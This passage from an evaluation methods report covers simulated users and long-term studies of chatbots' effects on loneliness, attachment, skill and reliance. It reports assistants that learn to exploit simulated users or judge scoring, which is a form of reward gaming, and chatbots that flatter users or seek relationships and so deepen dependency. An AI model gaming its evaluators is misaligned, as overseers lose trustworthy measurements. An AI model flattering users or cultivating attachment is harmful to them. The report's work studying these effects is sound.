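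Those results also suggest that the method is better at finding bad models than at ranking good ones. As writing assistants, 17 of the 18 models got average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, while Phi-3 Medium got 5.57.

### Training assistants with simulated users

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, which makes any flaws in the simulation matter more. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model with different simulated users. One simulated user was a model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model after training on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Then 283 people compared two of the assistants side by side while working on pieces of writing, such as blog posts.

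The two middle columns below show scores out of 100 from language-model judges, depending on which simulated user the assistant talked to.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with user trained on WildChat | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with user trained on WildChat | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

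An assistant trained with the role-playing user scored 20 points higher than the original when tested with that same user, but people didn't prefer it to the original. The two trained assistants also scored almost the same when tested with the role-playing user, but 57.3% of the time people preferred the one trained with the more realistic user.

Testing with the more realistic user ranked the three assistants more plausibly, but it still showed a 12-point improvement for the second assistant that people didn't notice. The same judges had scored the assistants during training, so some of that improvement may have come from learning what the judges scored highly.

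Suh and colleagues tested only small assistants with people, and only on writing, so the results may differ for leading models or other tasks.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies disagree partly because they use different standards for a good simulation. Zhou and colleagues compared behaviour and success rates for one agent. Dou and colleagues compared the order in which simulated users and people rated nine models, some of them much weaker than others. If simulated users raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the order would still be right even though the rates were wrong. But the inflation probably differs between agents, because an agent that is bad at asking questions benefits most from customers who volunteer everything. The Sim2Real study can't show how much this matters, since people talked to only one agent.

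The studies also differed in how much relevant human data they had for their simulated users. Dou and colleagues had a profile of each person, and Chang and colleagues had conversations about the same kind of quiz question. Most of the simulated customers in the Sim2Real study had only τ-bench's instructions.

Training a simulated user on human data from a different setting may not help much. One of the simulated customers, UserLM-8B, was trained on users' messages from WildChat, as was the more realistic user in Suh and colleagues' study. It scored only 62.0 on the Sim2Real index and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Many WildChat users ask for help with writing, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed hidden instruction.

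Training an assistant with a simulated user gives it many chances to exploit that user's habits. A simulation that is good enough for comparing finished products may therefore be too unrealistic for training. Developers can run into the same problem without training if they repeatedly test new versions with one simulated user and always keep the version that scores best.

### How to validate a simulated user

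An evaluator should treat a simulated user as a measuring instrument and check it against people for each new kind of task.

1. **Collect human conversations first.** They should come from people like the intended users, doing the same task with several systems. At least two groups of people should do the same tasks, because a simulated user can't be expected to agree with people more closely than people agree with one another.
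2. **Hold some of the data back.** The evaluator can use one part to write the prompt or train the simulated user, and should test it on different people and tasks. If the simulated user will be used to judge new systems, at least one system should also appear only in the test.
3. **Decide in advance how close is close enough.** The simulated user should also predict people's results better than the model-alone score does.
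4. **Compare averages, rankings and errors.** With only three systems, a simulated user that is no better than guessing will get the order right one time in six. With five, it will do so one time in 120. The evaluator should also check whether simulated users and people fail on the same tasks and at the same point in the conversation.
5. **Keep some people in the final evaluation.** Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The report should say whether the ranking stayed the same.

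The evaluator can also combine the two kinds of result instead of choosing between them. If people do a random sample of the tasks and simulated users do all of them, a better estimate of people's average score is:

estimate = H + b × (S_all − S_sample)

H is people's average score on the sampled tasks, S_sample is the simulated users' average on the same tasks, S_all is their average on all the tasks, and b is the slope of the line that predicts people's scores from simulated ones. Suppose people succeed on 64% of the sample, simulated users succeed on 75% of the sample and 80% of all the tasks, and b is 0.6. The sample was slightly harder than average, so people's estimated success rate on all the tasks is 64 + 0.6 × (80 − 75) = 67%.

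This method also shows how much human work a simulated user can save. If r is the correlation between simulated and human scores across tasks, and simulated users do far more tasks than people, then people need to do only about 1 − r² times as many tasks for the same precision. With ChatBench's correlation of 0.39 before training, people would need to do 85 tasks instead of 100. With the correlation of 0.65 after training, they would still need to do 58, so the simulated user would replace less than half of the human work.

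The evaluator should repeat the check whenever the model playing the user changes, since a new model can behave quite differently given the same prompt. The evaluator should also repeat it after a major change to the assistant, because people may respond to the changed assistant in ways that the earlier conversations don't cover.

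## Measuring effects that build up over repeated use

To find out whether using a chatbot makes people lonely or out of practice at arithmetic, an evaluator has to follow real users for weeks or months, because a simulated user can't undergo these changes, however many conversations it has.

Effects that build up over repeated use are hard to find in any single reply. A student loses almost nothing by asking a chatbot to solve one equation, but may never learn the method if they ask it to solve all of them, even though the replies could be equally correct.

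| Effect | What one session can show | What the evaluator has to measure later |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Whether someone accepts a wrong suggestion | Whether they check suggestions less than they did at first |
| Loss of skill | How well someone does with the model's help | How well they do without it, compared with people who never had it |
| Attachment | Whether someone enjoys the conversation | Whether they miss the model, or see less of other people |
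| Change of opinion | How far one conversation moves someone's view | Whether the view keeps moving, and whether the change lasts |

### How first impressions change over a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, through humour, displays of feeling and personal disclosures, and others avoided one.

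In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. Ratings of those versions then fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. After 19 more sessions, the gap had narrowed to about 11 − 19 × 0.36 = 4 points, so a one-session test would have overstated the lasting advantage almost threefold.

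Attachment grew over the same month. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points per week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so the sadness may not have built up steadily.

After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also scored 5 points higher on belief that AI really is conscious. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation, which had no detectable effect on this belief a month later.

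### Choosing a scenario, a measure and participants

Most safety tests would miss such changes, for three reasons. They score replies to single prompts, so no effect can accumulate. They use the same prompts for everyone, although a lonely teenager and a busy accountant will use a chatbot differently. And they measure what the model writes rather than how it affects the reader, so they can establish that a reply is manipulative without showing that it changes anyone's mind.

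An evaluator can start from a scenario, which combines what the user wants with how they work with the model. Someone with an essay to write might delegate all of it or ask for comments on their own draft, and they are more likely to miss out on practice if they delegate. The evaluator then writes down the steps by which the model's behaviour might change the user, to work out what to vary and what to measure. Finally, the evaluator chooses a source of evidence. Logs of real chats capture natural use but rarely show what caused a change. Trials do show this, though they are expensive and somewhat artificial. Simulated users are most useful where the risk to people would be too high.

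A three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose shorter experiments on flattery appeared earlier, shows how these choices fit together:

- **Scenario:** people seek advice about something unwise they have done or are considering, such as neglecting sleep. Uncritical agreement could do real damage here.
- **Behaviour to vary:** the same model agrees with the user, stays neutral or challenges them.
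- **Measures:** people report each week whether they would rather take a problem to the chatbot or to friends and family, how satisfying they find their social life, and how much time they spend with others.
- **Participants:** 1,364 US adults, most of whom had 12 conversations each, with a control group that had none.

Compared with the neutral version, the agreeable version reduced people's preference for human advice by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It also lowered their satisfaction with social interactions from 5.70 to 5.51, but did not detectably change how much time they spent with others.

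These effects are small. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, which is better evidence of a lasting effect than of a growing one. The control group completed only the first and last surveys, so the weekly measures can't show whether using a chatbot, even the neutral one, was better or worse than using none.

### The MIT and OpenAI study of loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions for four weeks. The conditions combined three kinds of chatbot (text, neutral voice, engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal, open-ended). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and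 problematic use.

They found no significant effect of the conditions on any of these outcomes. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, reported some differences between conditions, so accounts based on it are out of date.

The remaining findings are correlations. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), divides participants into tenths of roughly 100 people by total time spent with the chatbot. The heaviest users came to socialize less and depend more on it. But the study randomized which chatbot people had, not how much they used it, so people who were getting lonelier for other reasons may have turned to it more.

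Comparing the conditions among heavy users alone wouldn't solve this. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition in the top tenth, so the condition may have influenced who became a heavy user. The groups being compared would then no longer be alike.

The lack of significant effects doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either, because everyone in the study had one. The study could also have missed small differences between chatbots. With about 327 people per kind of chatbot, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × √(2/327), or about 0.22 standard deviations, before adjusting for people's starting scores.

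### Comparing chatbot users with people who carry on as usual

A much larger French trial included the missing comparison. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while another group carried on as usual. The first group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI generally found it pleasant.

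The trial's plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, calculates that 4,000 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. A statistically significant result in a trial this large can therefore still mean a very small change for each person.

Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics with a model for a month had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Whether the model sought a relationship made no detectable difference, so the topic may matter more than the model's personality.

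The French control group had no daily task, so the harm could have come from dwelling on one's problems every day, with or without AI. A study described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) had a better comparison because every group had a daily task. For two weeks, 296 new university students texted a fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal. But with about 100 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small harm or benefit.

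Longer studies have had to rely on observation. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation, while feeling disconnected, as measured by a broader scale of social connection, predicted more chatbot use later. An evaluator using only one of these measures would probably have reached a much simpler conclusion.

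### Losing a skill and failing to learn one

To measure an effect on skill, an evaluator has to test people without the model before and after a period of use, and compare them with people who never had it:

effect on skill = (after − before) for AI users − (after − before) for the control group

Suppose AI users' scores rise from 60% to 62% while the control group's rise from 60% to 70%. The effect is 2 − 10 = −8 points because the AI users learned less than the control group, even though nobody lost a skill.

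Scores people achieve with the model's help can't replace these tests. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who used AI did worse once they had to work alone, while those who hadn't asked for its help kept improving.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people who did arithmetic or reading tasks. After losing access to AI, people performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. But the sessions were brief, and suddenly losing a tool may itself be discouraging.

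The evidence over longer periods is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had access. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so better students may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

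*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign of harm after the assistant was removed, but the follow-up came immediately and covered the same task.

The most discussed evidence on experienced professionals doesn't involve a language model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of procedures without AI afterwards. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, so the drop isn't clear evidence of lost skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of AI-assisted checking in which people's accuracy just after using AI fell from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so this decline isn't clear evidence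 of lost skill either.

### What diaries and transcripts add

Diaries can reveal uses of a model that researchers didn't think of when designing a trial, and how people's use changes over time. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked patients in China to keep a diary for four weeks. In each entry, patients explained why they had consulted a model, attached a link or screenshot, and said whether it had affected a decision. They also recorded visits to doctors. The researchers later used the entries to prompt discussion in interviews.

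The final 25 patients wrote 587 entries about consultations. Of these, 478 involved only models, 80 both models and clinicians, and 29 only clinicians. One patient went to hospital after two models recommended an ear examination. Another compared three surgical options for thyroid cancer before choosing one. A third, recovering from surgery, asked every day about things like food, sleep and exercise. A test of diagnosis would miss most of these uses. An evaluator could use such entries to choose better scenarios for a trial.

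The study can't show whether the models improved anyone's health, because it had no comparison group. It also probably overstates how much patients use models, because the researchers paid $1.50 for each entry about a consultation and nothing for days without one. Of the 42 people recruited, seven left and the researchers excluded ten whose entries were too brief or irrelevant.

Transcripts can also show changes that people don't report. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days (*Tailored to you*, 2026). For some of them, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations. On questionnaires, these people reported sharing no more about themselves than the control group did, but the number of personal disclosures in their messages rose faster, by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 in the control group.

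### Dropout, changing models and privacy

If a chatbot makes some people lonelier and they are the ones who drop out of a long study, the study will underestimate the harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and only 439 of 1,182 people returned. The researchers used a statistical correction, but with 63% of people missing, the results depend heavily on the correction's assumptions.

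Fréget and colleagues planned to use Lee bounds, a check for when one group loses more people than the other. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 84.3% of people with AI finished, compared with 90% of the control group. The extra finishers make up (90 − 84.3)/90 = 6.3% of the control group's finishers. To check a result on loneliness, an evaluator would remove the loneliest 6.3% of the control group's finishers and recalculate the effect, then do the same with the least lonely 6.3% removed instead. If having the chatbot never makes anyone more likely to finish, the true effect for people who would finish in either group lies between the two results, apart from sampling error.

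A change over several weeks can also come from an update to the model. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using an open-weight model, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4o. That version dated from November 2024, so it was over a year old when the experiments ran in early 2026. An evaluator testing a live product can separate the two causes by having people start in different weeks. An update will then affect everyone on the same date, while an effect of repeated use will appear after each person has used the product for about the same length of time.

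Protecting participants' privacy limits what researchers can explain. Fréget and colleagues never saw the conversations, which probably made people more willing to talk freely. They had predicted that AI might either help people reflect or encourage them to brood, but without transcripts it is hard to tell why loneliness rose. As a compromise, researchers could ask a smaller group for permission to read their chats, though those who agree may have less personal conversations.

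### Exposing people to a suspected harm

Researchers can more easily justify assigning people to a chatbot when they don't know whether it will help or hurt, as in the French trial. They still need to check for harm early. Akbulut and colleagues first ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions in every condition. This protected participants, but it also meant that the main study tested a safer model than the pilot had. At the end of the main study, they told participants what they had been testing and let them have their data deleted.

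Cao and colleagues warned patients that models couldn't replace medical care, but did not correct anything the models said during the study. This kept the patients' behaviour natural, but it would be hard to defend if someone were about to act on dangerous advice. A clinician could read the entries each day and step in when necessary, and the researchers could report each intervention among the study's results.

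Another option is to recruit people who already talk to chatbots often and ask a randomly chosen half to cut down. This adds no new exposure, but the most attached users might refuse, like the developers who wouldn't work without AI in METR's second trial.

### Deciding which changes count as harm

More use isn't necessarily harmful. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and the word games were more habit-forming than Replika in a follow-up four weeks later.

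Kirk and colleagues looked for a narrower pattern, in which people grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less. They found it in 23% of participants and called it a sign of dependency. It was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version of the model than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is a reason for concern, but it isn't a clinical diagnosis, and some of these people may have been content.

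An evaluator should decide before the study which changes would count as harm. Becoming lonelier and losing a skill one needs are fairly clear cases. It is harder to say whether someone is worse off for coming to prefer a chatbot's advice to a friend's. The evaluator can report that change without calling it a harm, then show participants how their answers have shifted and ask whether they mind.

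### Using short tests to screen for risks

Long trials and laboratory studies are both too slow to repeat for every new model. Once a trial has linked a behaviour to an effect on people, though, an evaluator can test other models for the behaviour alone. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models for relationship-seeking on 100 prompts. The typical model from 2025 scored about the same as their own model did when set to 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Attachment peaked at 0.5, which suggests that ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. Evaluators can't use a simple cut-off, however, because people were less attached at the maximum setting than at 0.5.

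Researchers can use simulated users to run weeks' worth of conversations without putting anyone at risk. These simulations can show whether a model flatters more or claims to have feelings more often in the twentieth session than in the first, but not how the conversations would affect a person.

Short tests with people can give useful warnings. After one conversation with the agreeable model, Ibrahim and colleagues' participants expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. That fits the lower social satisfaction in the three-week trial. But first reactions can also mislead. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people whose model had a profile of them were initially 0.39 points less willing to take its advice than the control group. The gap closed by about 0.05 points per session, so it had roughly halved by the fifth.

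A test of a single conversation can also miss an effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, a month with a relationship-seeking model made people more interested in future AI companionship, while one conversation had no detectable effect. A model that does badly on a short test should therefore go through a longer trial before release. So should a model that people will confide in every day, even if it passes the short test.
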